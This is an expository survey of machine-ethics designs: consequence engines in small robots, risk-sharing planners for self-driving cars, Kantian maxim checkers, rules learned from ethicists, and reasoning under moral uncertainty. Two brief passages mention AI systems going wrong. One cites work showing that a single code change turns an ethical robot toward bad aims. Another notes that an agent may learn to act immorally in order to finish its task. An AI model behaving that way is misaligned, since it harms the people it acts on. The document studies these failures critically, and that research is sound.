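In an article for Robohub, Winfield described the engine as a governor that runs alongside the controller and only rules actions out. That description fits a robot avoiding a hole better than one rescuing someone, because an ordinary controller would never propose driving at a person. The engine has to add that option before it can rule out the others.

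### Trials with stand-in humans

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the engine. Robot H stood in for the human and could not detect the "hole", a virtual square 60 cm across. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the robot had. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half-second between decisions it could simulate about 30 actions, each for ten seconds ahead. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and A's goal. Instead of using the simple table, Winfield and colleagues scored each point by its closeness to the goal and, when H was in danger, also by its closeness to H, which counted for more.

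Alone in the arena, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its course and cut across H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away. A succeeded in every run.

Then the team added a second "human", H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. It saved neither in 14 runs, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted by Gizmodo. Nothing in the engine favoured either human, and it recalculated from scratch every half-second, so A could try to reach both and arrive too late for each. When A saved one, small differences in starting time or position had usually broken the tie.

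Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule, arguing that it would need an ethical justification as well as an engineering one. But leaving it out also had ethical consequences. A never failed when it had only one human to save, so a robot that committed to either of the two would probably have saved at least one in most of the runs where A saved nobody.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO, a small humanoid robot, and gave it a version of Asimov's laws. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the e-puck engine tried every action on its grid, whereas this one sampled a few. It considered the two places to which either robot might go, and three points on the human's predicted path where it might step in. It scored safety by the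 predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the danger:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

If the human's safety score was 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, the action's score depended only on the human's safety. Above 0.75, it depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was obeying an order. This threshold stopped a tiny gain in safety for someone already safe from outweighing everything else.

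Vanderelst and Winfield plot five runs of each of their four experiments. The robot turned away from a dangerous place when nobody had sent it there, but went when the "human" ordered it to. It blocked the "human" from walking into danger, although this brought the robot closer to the danger. In the last experiment, it had an order to go elsewhere, but it blocked the "human" first and obeyed afterwards.

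Nobody in these trials objected to being blocked. The robot considers an order only when the person is safe, so its score does not account for someone who knowingly accepts a risk, such as the woman who has fallen and wants no ambulance. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that changing one line of code can make the same system serve bad aims.

Some critics say that robots like these are merely safer, not ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, reply with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. Most people would call that a moral act, and Winfield and colleagues argue that a robot doing the same carries out its designers' good intentions. But a railing around the hole would also carry out its designers' good intentions. *Machine Ethics* also quotes a moral philosopher whose smaller claim is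 easier to accept, that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences.

### Two plans and three scores

The e-puck engine simulated one future for each action. In reality H might turn or stop, so a fuller prediction gives each possible outcome a probability. The expected harm, or risk, that action *a* brings to person *i* is then

*R*ᵢ(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *h*ᵢ(*o*)

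where *p* is the probability of outcome *o* and *h*ᵢ is the harm to that person, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. This is the expected-value formula with harm in place of value and a separate sum for each person. It leaves open how to combine the sums, and that can decide the case.

Suppose a robot has two plans that each put two people at risk. Plan A exposes each person to a risk of 0.02, while Plan B exposes one to 0.035 and the other to 0.001.

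| Scoring rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.040 | 0.036 | B |
| Worst individual risk | 0.020 | 0.035 | A |
| Difference between the two | 0 | 0.034 | A |

The predictions are the same in every row, so even a perfect simulator could not settle the choice.

If a fleet of robots faced this choice a thousand times, plan B would cause 36 units of expected harm instead of plan A's 40, but it would raise one person's risk by three quarters to achieve that 10% reduction. The choice between the plans depends a good deal on whether the same people are exposed each time. If chance decides who is exposed, everyone's average risk under plan B is 0.018, which is lower than under plan A, and people have little reason to object. If the exposed person is always a cyclist and the other is always in a car, plan B makes drivers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk.

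### Sharing out risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a self-driving car planner that combines such rules. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user it has detected. It calculates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of where the others will go, and the harm from a formula fitted to American crash records. The formula uses the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and area of impact. The planner does not count property damage or take age or sex into account.

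The planner then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. This limit could stop a car from overtaking a group of cyclists. It cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move. A limit of 0.03 for any one person would exclude plan B before the planner weighed any paths.

Among the remaining paths, the planner looks for the lowest cost, which also covers speed and comfort. The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum:

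risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × greatest harm − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

On the first two terms, plan A scores 0.02*w*₁ and plan B scores 0.018*w*₁ + 0.034*w*₂. A lower score is better, so plan B ranks first only if the designers give average risk more than 17 times the weight of equality.

Geisslinger and colleagues take the third term from John Rawls, the political philosopher who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. The term measures the greatest possible *harm* and ignores how probable it is, so it can rank plans differently from a rule that minimises the worst individual *risk*. Suppose that plan A gives each of two people a 2 per cent chance of the worst harm, scored as 1, while plan B gives one person a 7 per cent chance of a harm of 0.5 and the other a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1. The risks are those in the table.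 The greatest harm is 1 under plan A and 0.5 under plan B, so B scores better on this term. With equal weights, the term also outweighs the others, because it isn't multiplied by a small probability. Geisslinger and colleagues raise the harm to a power to shrink it, but this has no effect on a harm of 1.

The last term reduces the weight given to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. This is partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out and relying on the car to stop. As printed, the formula may discount too much, because it averages the risk, but not the discount, over all road users. With two road users, these two terms would reward the car for endangering anyone more than half responsible. Dividing the discount by the number of road users would correct this. Judging responsibility is harder, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their planner cannot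 distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, with its weights set equal, with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Among the hundred highest risks for each group, pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under their planner than under the selfish one, with little added risk to the car. But in the simulated accidents, road users outside the car suffered about as much harm in total under their planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They could not test the discount for responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The planner's answer to the problem of plans A and B depends on the weights and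 the maximum risk, which they leave to a future social consensus.

### Choosing what can be defended afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way to choose under uncertainty, called hypothetical retrospection. A person imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice would still be defensible. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

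Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii illustrates the procedure. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because they had an even chance of something far better than an apple, but someone who takes the apple has to admit to passing up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the toss.

For every possible outcome of every action, the algorithm creates an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there. The outcomes of other actions can attack this argument. An attack succeeds if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

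- Did this outcome violate a principle that the other outcome did not?
- Was this action more likely than the other to violate it?

Because of the second question, bad luck alone does not count against a choice. The algorithm picks an action whose outcomes nobody can successfully attack. If no such action exists, it picks the action most likely to lead to such an outcome.

The test case is an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library's records show that all the other students borrowed a particular book. Recommending it would use the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they would find out. If the library recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student will use it, which would raise the chance of passing from 30 to 70 per cent. Recommending the book therefore gives the student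 a 54 per cent chance of passing.

If only passing matters, the algorithm recommends the book. It also recommends it if the others finding out is as bad as passing is good. If their finding out is five times as bad, recommending the book scores 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 and keeping quiet scores 0.30, so the algorithm keeps quiet. Its choice changes at 4.8 times, and nobody could say whether a breach of privacy is 4.7 or 4.9 times as bad as a pass is good.

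In these versions the procedure gives the same answer as expected value. With a single utilitarian scale it always will, apart from ties, because only an action with a higher expected value can make a successful attack. The procedure adds something to an expected-value calculation when there are several principles. When Kolker and colleagues count only passing as a benefit and add a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book is attacked. If the library keeps quiet, the only outcome attacked is the one where the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. Keeping quiet therefore wins, because it has a 0.3 probability of an outcome that isn't attacked, compared with 0 for recommending the book. The algorithm can also output which argument defeated which, so a student could dispute the reasoning.

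Kolker and colleagues let designers put some goods in a higher class, where any amount outweighs any amount of the goods below it. This avoids having to decide, for example, how many apples a holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues concede that the method goes wrong when the higher good is very unlikely, because someone following it would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of a holiday in Hawaii.

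### Learning the scores from people

Engineers could also learn the scores from human judgements. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with a program meant to take over from a self-driving car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The program can keep the car going straight or swerve it left or right.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were on each path. A codebook gave each scenario two "correct" answers, one utilitarian and one Kantian. The utilitarian answer was the path that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to go straight, so a program could get full marks without using any information about the scenario. They treat the Kantian condition only as a check that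 their software worked. The rule is also a doubtful version of Kantianism, because hitting a pedestrian is usually a side effect of swerving, not a means to anything.

For the human judgements, two people from a college, neither of whom had studied these theories, compared pairs of responses and chose the more ethical. A reward model learned a score *R* for each response, so that the probability of people preferring *x* to *y* was

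*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*))))

The driving program then learned by trial and error to earn high rewards. The learned score made up 70 per cent of the reward, and basic safety constraints made up the rest.

The program matched the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios with the human feedback, and in a peak of 90.3 per cent without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned the ethics people practise.

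The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The trained program never swerved left, although this was the utilitarian answer in half of the scenarios. People who admire self-sacrifice have no reason to object to swerving left in particular, so a failure of learning seems more likely. According to one of the paper's captions, the cause was a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the preferences. Two raters are also too few to separate a human tendency from personal quirks, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. The 90.3 per cent score is not very informative either, because a few lines of code that counted the pedestrians on each path would score 100 per cent.

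A clean result from thousands of raters could show which risks people accept, which could help set the weights that Geisslinger and colleagues left open. It could also show that people reject a theory once they see what it recommends, but not that they are right to reject it. The low score does not show that either, because it measures disagreement with a codebook. The choice of raters also matters, because someone who admires self-sacrifice while looking at a screen may feel differently in the passenger seat. Earlier research found that people want a car that protects its passengers when they are the passengers.

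### How far ahead, for whom and at what cost

A consequentialist robot has to limit how far ahead it predicts. A ten-second simulation is enough for an e-puck near a hole, but for the woman on the floor it would show no difference between calling for help and doing nothing, because the harm of lying there builds up over hours.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends hypothetical retrospection to sequences of actions, and one of its examples shows why it matters how far ahead a planner looks. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −6 over one hour and −8.4 over two. Stealing has an expected value of −5, because Hal or Carla may still die.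 If the theft itself carries a penalty of 2, stealing scores −7, so a planner that looks one hour ahead will wait, and one that looks two hours ahead will steal.

In the same work, when Kolker and colleagues ranked Carla's life above Hal's, their planner chose a course that posed no risk to her. When they ranked the two equally or put Hal first, it chose one that posed some risk to her. They also object to scoring every harm on one scale, because if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death.

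Designers who decide whose harm counts must also decide which facts about a person to use. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, as ethics committees recommend, so that a car cannot value one life above another. A care robot can hardly ignore a person's physical condition. As Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out in *Machine Ethics*, a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and the presence of a nurse also changes the risk. The care robot uses frailty to estimate how badly a fall would hurt someone, not how much that person matters. This seems to justify the difference, though a car could use age in the same way, since the same impact does more damage to an old pedestrian. None of these scores includes harm to people the sensors miss.

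Computing time grows quickly as a robot looks more actions ahead. The e-puck engine could simulate 30 actions in half a second. At the same speed, following each with a second action would give 900 combinations and take about 15 seconds. Adding a third would give 27,000 combinations and take seven and a half minutes, and H would reach the hole long before the engine finished. The 2025 planner avoids some of this work by dropping unpromising sequences early. It solved versions of the insulin case in 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but that case has only a few states and choices.

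Predicting consequences is only part of the computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) imagines an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any action's outcome, and points out that finding the best combination of actions can still take too long. An agent that can include or leave out each of five actions has 32 combinations to compare, and every further action doubles the number. Engineers usually settle for an approximate answer, and for some problems they can prove how far it may fall short of the best. When the quantity is harm to people, someone has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable, and the answer may differ from case to case.

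## Duties, reasons and the settling of conflicts

A robot that follows duties can skip some of the prediction that slows down a consequentialist robot, but it needs a way to identify its duties. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test, the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and in its simplest form it consists of an action and a purpose.

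Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could check the maxim behind a proposed action for contradictions, then class the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It could also store subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules to help with the check. Powers foresaw two difficulties. The check might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory, and the reasoning might be non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion the machine has already drawn. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, therefore compared plain deduction from facts with commonsense reasoning that allows exceptions, and with a process like the one by which people revise their beliefs.

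### A false promise, step by step

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, worked out such a check in full. Karli wants to travel but has no money. Her maxim is "I will make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money to travel." The check has three steps:

1. Turn the maxim into a universal law by replacing the names with variables. Everyone who wants travel money now makes a false promise to somebody: ∀*x* (Wills(*x*, *x* has travel money) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, false promise to *y*)).
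2. Suppose that Karli acts on her maxim in the world where this law holds. As a rational agent, she takes her false promise to be an effective way of getting the money.
3. Look for a contradiction between the first two steps. If there is one, the maxim is impermissible.

The machine cannot find a contradiction without some knowledge of the world. Olson supplies three facts:

- Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
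- A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The universal law and the first fact imply that somebody makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises to repay, so, given the second fact, Karli's promise will not get her the money. This contradicts step 2, where she took the promise to be a way of getting the money. The machine therefore rejects the maxim, although nobody programmed it with a rule against lying.

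Read literally, the third fact means that one false promise anywhere ends all belief in promises. Karli's own false promise is enough, so the contradiction already arises in step 2, without the universal law. If the machine were also told that somebody had once lied about a loan, it would have to infer that even honest promises bring in no money, and it would forbid honest borrowing too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and suggests adding quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

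Leaving out the third fact is no better, because the rule permits any maxim that doesn't lead to a contradiction, and without that fact there is no contradiction. A robot will therefore permit more maxims when it has less information about how people react.

Olson also derives a duty to help others. Karli cannot will a world in which nobody helps anybody, because willing anything requires being alive, and staying alive requires help from others at some point. This does not obviously apply to a robot, which is not alive. The argument also supports only a duty to help someone at some time, which would not tell a care robot whether to help the woman on the floor now.

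### Maxims that slip through

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements a similar test in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, with about 100 lines of code on top of an existing logic of obligation. The program proved that lying is prohibited, given the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people without anyone believing it. By the same reasoning, the care robot's lie about the junkyard is prohibited, since it works only if the old man believes it.

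Singh's maxims include the circumstances of an action, which can let a wrong action pass the test. In Singh's example, a man named John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. The maxim passes because few people have that name, so their lies would not destroy trust. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, but a misleading description of the action can also let a wrong action pass. If Karli murders Jan and the action is described to the machine as "destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the maxim may pass.

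The way an act is described can decide the verdict, even when the description is careful. Singh's program permits someone to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his intended victim. It follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who describes this as lying to a liar, because the murderer is hiding his purpose. Korsgaard accepts that the argument fails if he openly says why he has come, although most people would think the lie at least as justified in that case.

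John Hooker (not the Hooker who compared decision procedures) and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), try to close the loophole by requiring that a maxim be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Such appointments are rare enough that the city would tolerate this even if every driver did it. But he would presumably also use the siren if he were late to collect his children. His real reason is that being on time is important, and if every driver acted on that, the city would crack down. With a robot, somebody has to do this questioning on the engineers' behalf, because the conditions in the code may be narrower than the reason for writing them.

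A well-described maxim can still leave a conflict unresolved. Suppose a robot's maxim is "I will call an ambulance against her wishes in order to get her treated." If every robot did this, ambulances would still come and crews would still treat people, at least until owners began switching their robots off. The opposite maxim, "I will not call, in order to respect her refusal", also passes, so on this reading Kant's test permits both.

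### Learning a principle from ethicists

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people have several prima facie duties that can conflict, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. He gave no formula for weighing them and relied instead on the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to use machine learning to extract a formula from such convictions.

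Their first system of this kind, MedEthEx, advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. EthEl applied the method to a robot that reminds old people to take their medication and decides when to tell an overseer, such as a doctor, about a refusal. GenEth extended the method to any field, letting an ethicist enter cases and have the program look for a principle.

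Hooker and Kim describe one of the Andersons' cases. A doctor has prescribed a drug for a particular time, and it will make the patient slightly more comfortable. The patient, when reminded, does not want to take it then. The system can notify the overseer or not, and it scores each option by how far it satisfies or violates three duties:

| Option | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
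| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Ethicists judge that the system should not notify, and the case becomes a training example. The program subtracts the second row from the first to get (0, +2, −4), the gain or loss on each duty from notifying. It collects many such triples with their verdicts and applies inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here the rule sets minimum values for these differences. The program raises one of the minimums if the rule covers a case in which the ethicists opposed intervening, and adds an alternative clause if the rule misses a case in which they favoured it.

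According to Hooker and Kim, the learned principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. In the medication case, the refusal is fully autonomous and the loss is small, so the system does not send a notification.

Adding up the scores would give the same answer here, with totals of −1 for notifying and +1 for not notifying. The two methods differ when more is at stake. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored −2 on harm and −2 on benefit, and challenging it scored +2 on both, the totals would be −2 for accepting and +2 for challenging. Under the learned principle, the refusal would still stand. The principle therefore protects a competent refusal absolutely, which some ethicists would dispute for a life-saving drug.

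The Andersons compared their systems' answers with those of ethicists. MedEthEx learned its principle from four of the eighteen possible cases, and its answers to the other fourteen matched the consensus among ethicists. To test GenEth, they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of the 140 answers (88 per cent) agreed with the system's. These results are good evidence that a short rule can reproduce expert opinion about cases already reduced to a few scores. But a person told the systems whether the patient's refusal was fully autonomous, which a robot in a real home would first have to work out for itself.

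### Intuition and autonomy

Hooker and Kim object to any training of a machine on ethicists' intuitions, because an intuition is not an argument and experiments show that morally irrelevant cues can sway people's intuitions. They add that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's, but their evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with ethicists' behaviour. Their objection is stronger when they ask what the system should do if the ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not make such decisions. But a robot beside a woman who has refused an ambulance cannot avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice.

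Their other objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim argue that the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would gain from violating it. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the Andersons' learned principle does not add them up. It protects a fully autonomous decision however large the competing benefit. The objection does show that a scale from −2 to +2 has no natural way to represent the number of people affected.

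Hooker and Kim's alternative derives duties from the form of reasons. They treat every action as the result of an action plan, "if conditions *C* hold, do *A*", and regard the programmer, not the machine, as the agent who must be able to justify it. The first requirement is a version of Kant's test. Agent *a* must be able to believe rationally that the following is possible:

*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))

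In words, the conditions hold for *a*, *a* acts, and everyone else for whom they hold does the same. A shoplifter who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails the test. If everyone with that reason stole, the shop would lock its watches away and he could no longer get away with it.

The second requirement is to respect autonomy, which means not interfering with other people's action plans. Plans have conditions, so whether an action interferes with a plan depends on the circumstances. If you plan to cross a road when no cars are coming, pulling you back interferes with your plan when the road is clear, but not when a car is coming that you have not noticed. You never planned to cross in front of a car. Consent works the same way, because someone who agrees to be stopped under certain conditions has no plan to act under them.

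This is more informative than a score of −2 because it lets a robot consider what the fallen woman's refusal was conditional on. If she refused because she thought she was only bruised, and the robot can see that she is bleeding, then calling for help might not interfere with her plan. However, the robot has to guess the conditions, and a designer who wanted to overrule people could always attribute a convenient one to them. Hooker and Kim also hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons, so some other principle would have to protect a confused patient.

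### A delivery robot at a bridge

A robot could also learn its duties one at a time, from corrections. For her thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz built a simulated agent that learns this way. The agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People move about nearby, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent could also knock someone off the bridge as it crosses.

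An agent trained only to deliver packages would ignore all of this. Dargasz gave hers a separate reasoning unit based on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, in which a fact supports an obligation unless a stronger reason defeats it. Once trained, the unit holds two such rules:

- δ₁: if someone is in the water, rescue them.
- δ₂: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

Sometimes a robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing past somebody on a bridge. It then cannot follow both the rule to rescue people and the rule against pushing people, so it also needs an order of priority between the rules.

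The agent learns the rules and their order from a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders. At first it has no rule about people in the water and continues with its delivery while someone drowns. The judge then tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule δ₁. Once it has both rules and they conflict, it learns which should come first from the judge's verdict on what it did. It applies what it has learned wherever the same facts hold, so it does not need a new correction for each position of the people and the package.

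The agent's obligations not to push and to rescue constrain its actions in different ways. It can obey "do not push" by avoiding certain actions, so a filter called a shield can block any move that would break the rule. A rescue takes a series of well-chosen moves, which a filter cannot produce, so the agent uses a neural network trained specifically for rescues and puts its delivery on hold until the rescue is over.

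In Dargasz's experiments, the agent learned its reasons from a judge's feedback and acted on them. But the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that the agent can recover an ordering of reasons that somebody has already written down. They don't show whether it can learn from human judges, who disagree with one another and change their minds.

Dargasz also suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it puts rescue first and pushes a person off the bridge to save someone from drowning. This seems doubtful in the world the thesis describes, because the person pushed will also drown unless the agent gets back in time. Whether to push should depend on the chance of saving both people, which a priority order between two rules does not reflect.

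### Reasons that lose but still count

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains what is wrong with fixed orders of this kind. Metanormative theory studies the concepts that moral theories share, such as "right", "good" and "reason". It distinguishes an overall verdict from the considerations that contribute to it. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and you see a child drowning, it is right overall to save the child. But the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why you owe your friend an apology.

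Knoks and Slavkovik apply the distinction to a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which an agent satisfies its values in a fixed order, starting with the most important. They approve of giving the agent several values, because a single reward number cannot represent different kinds of reason. But they object to the fixed order, because philosophers generally hold that which of two considerations outweighs the other can change with the situation. The list also includes the agent's own task, which designers may rank above some of the moral values, so the agent may learn to behave immorally to complete it.

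The first of these criticisms also applies to Dargasz's agent, unless its rules describe situations in enough detail for the priority to vary. Her agent does better at keeping its reasons separate. A robot that had to overrule the fallen woman could still treat her refusal as a reason to tell her what it was doing and to apologise, which it could not do if it had merged all its reasons into one score.

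Keeping track of reasons also makes some disputes between moral theories less urgent. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that people dying for lack of a doctor is a reason to donate to Doctors Without Borders. They disagree about why it is a reason, with the utilitarian citing bad consequences and the Kantian citing human dignity. An engineer can often program the reason without settling that disagreement. This approach fails when the theories give the same reasons different weights.

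### Two theories without a common unit

Suppose a robot's designers have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 70 per cent in theory A and 30 per cent in theory B. Theory A favours calling help for the woman by 1 unit, and theory B favours waiting by 5.

The designers could have the robot follow the likelier theory, in which case it calls. Or they could maximise expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means how strongly a theory recommends an action. For each action, the robot multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, as in an expected-value calculation:

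| Action | Theory A (0.7) | Theory B (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

The robot now waits, because the less likely theory has more at stake.

The result depends on theory A's 1 and theory B's 5 being in the same unit. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), compare a theory that scores actions in "utils" with one that uses "micro-utils". The second gets undue weight only because its numbers are larger. If theory B used a unit five times as large, it would score waiting at 1, the weighted total for waiting would fall to 0.3, and the robot would call. There is no agreed way to convert between a utilitarian's units of welfare and a deontologist's units of wrongness, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that some theories are fundamentally incomparable. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) also allows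 for theories that only rank actions. If theory B were one of these, it would rank waiting above calling but give no score to multiply by the theory's weight.

Designers could try giving each theory the same distance between its best and worst options. With only two options, the robot would then always follow the theory with the larger credence, because the difference between the options, here calling and waiting, would be 1 under both theories. The robot would lose the information that the matter is grave according to theory B, assuming that the 5 represented this in the first place.

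Weighting by credence also lets an unlikely theory determine the decision. If the designers gave a credence of 0.001 to a third theory on which overruling a refusal was wrong by 10,000 units, that theory would contribute 10 units in favour of waiting, far more than the other two together. An absolute prohibition, represented as an infinite penalty, would outweigh any finite value at any credence above zero. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes methods that avoid it.

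Ecoffet and Lehman suggest combining the theories that can be compared and treating the rest as voters. Kolker and colleagues let designers rank theories, so that a higher theory always prevails over a lower one without any conversion of units. If the designers have no preference between two theories, they can rank them equally, and the planner uses hypothetical retrospection to choose. When one theory ranks above another, however, the slightest concern under the higher theory outweighs the gravest concern under the lower one, as with ranked goods.

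In practice, finding another option may help more than finding the right formula. Suppose the robot can also ask the woman again in two minutes. This scores 0.8 under theory A, almost as good as calling, and 4.5 under theory B, almost as good as waiting. Its weighted total is 0.56 + 1.35 = 1.91, which beats both other options. It would still win if theory B's scale spanned anywhere from about 0.52 to 18.6 units instead of 5, so the designers would need only a very rough idea of how the two theories' units compare. The advantage disappears if the woman is deteriorating so fast that two minutes is too long under theory A.

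### Why virtue ethics resists conversion

Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is, roughly, what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. A programmer cannot easily use this definition, because it refers to a person rather than to features of the situation that a robot could check. Virtue ethicists have rules, such as "be kind" and "be honest", but following them requires knowing what is kind or honest in each case. Calling an ambulance might be kind to one person and insulting to another. Aristotle thought people learn to see the difference through practice and experience, and did not think anyone could write this skill down as a complete set of instructions.

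Virtue also includes wanting and feeling the right things, so a person who visits a sick friend resentfully does the right thing but lacks the virtue. Knoks and Slavkovik set virtue and vice aside as less directly relevant to machine ethics, and builders who care only about what a robot does have some reason to agree.

Machine learning may suit virtue ethics better in one respect, since a learning program and a person learning virtue both improve by practice. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, describe virtue in Aristotle's sense as something people acquire through habituation. But a trainer still has to rely on a person of good judgement or another theory to decide which of the program's actions to reward. Even if training produces kind behaviour, it may not produce a kind character. Virtue ethics is probably more useful to designers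 as a source of questions about manner, such as how patiently a robot should ask the woman whether she is sure.

### Conforming to a rule and acting for a reason

Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, and Kant concluded that such honesty has no moral worth. Chakraborty and Bhuyan argue that machines are in a worse position than the shopkeeper, and may conform to every duty without ever acting morally. For Kant, acting from duty means setting aside inclinations that may conflict with it and adopting a law as one's own through reason. A machine that runs the categorical imperative as an algorithm has no inclinations to set aside, and it got the law from a programmer.

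Developers mostly evaluate the ethics of AI systems by their behaviour. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and an understanding of the norms that govern it, and that someone must be accountable for the results.

Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI cannot be a moral agent in Kant's sense but denies that this rules out Kantian robots. People can use the universal-law test to select the maxims a machine acts on, whether or not the machine has a will. We judge a sniffer dog by how well it finds drugs, without praising or blaming it morally. Some philosophers object that duties apply only to moral agents, so it makes no sense to hold a machine to them. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a duty not to deceive also protects the listener, who is just as badly misled whether or not the speaker has free will.

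Sanwoolu also suggests that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, could fill the role of practical judgement by picking out the morally important facts when forming a maxim. This would help with badly described maxims. But the verdict would then depend largely on the model's description, and the universal-law test cannot check whether that description is fair.

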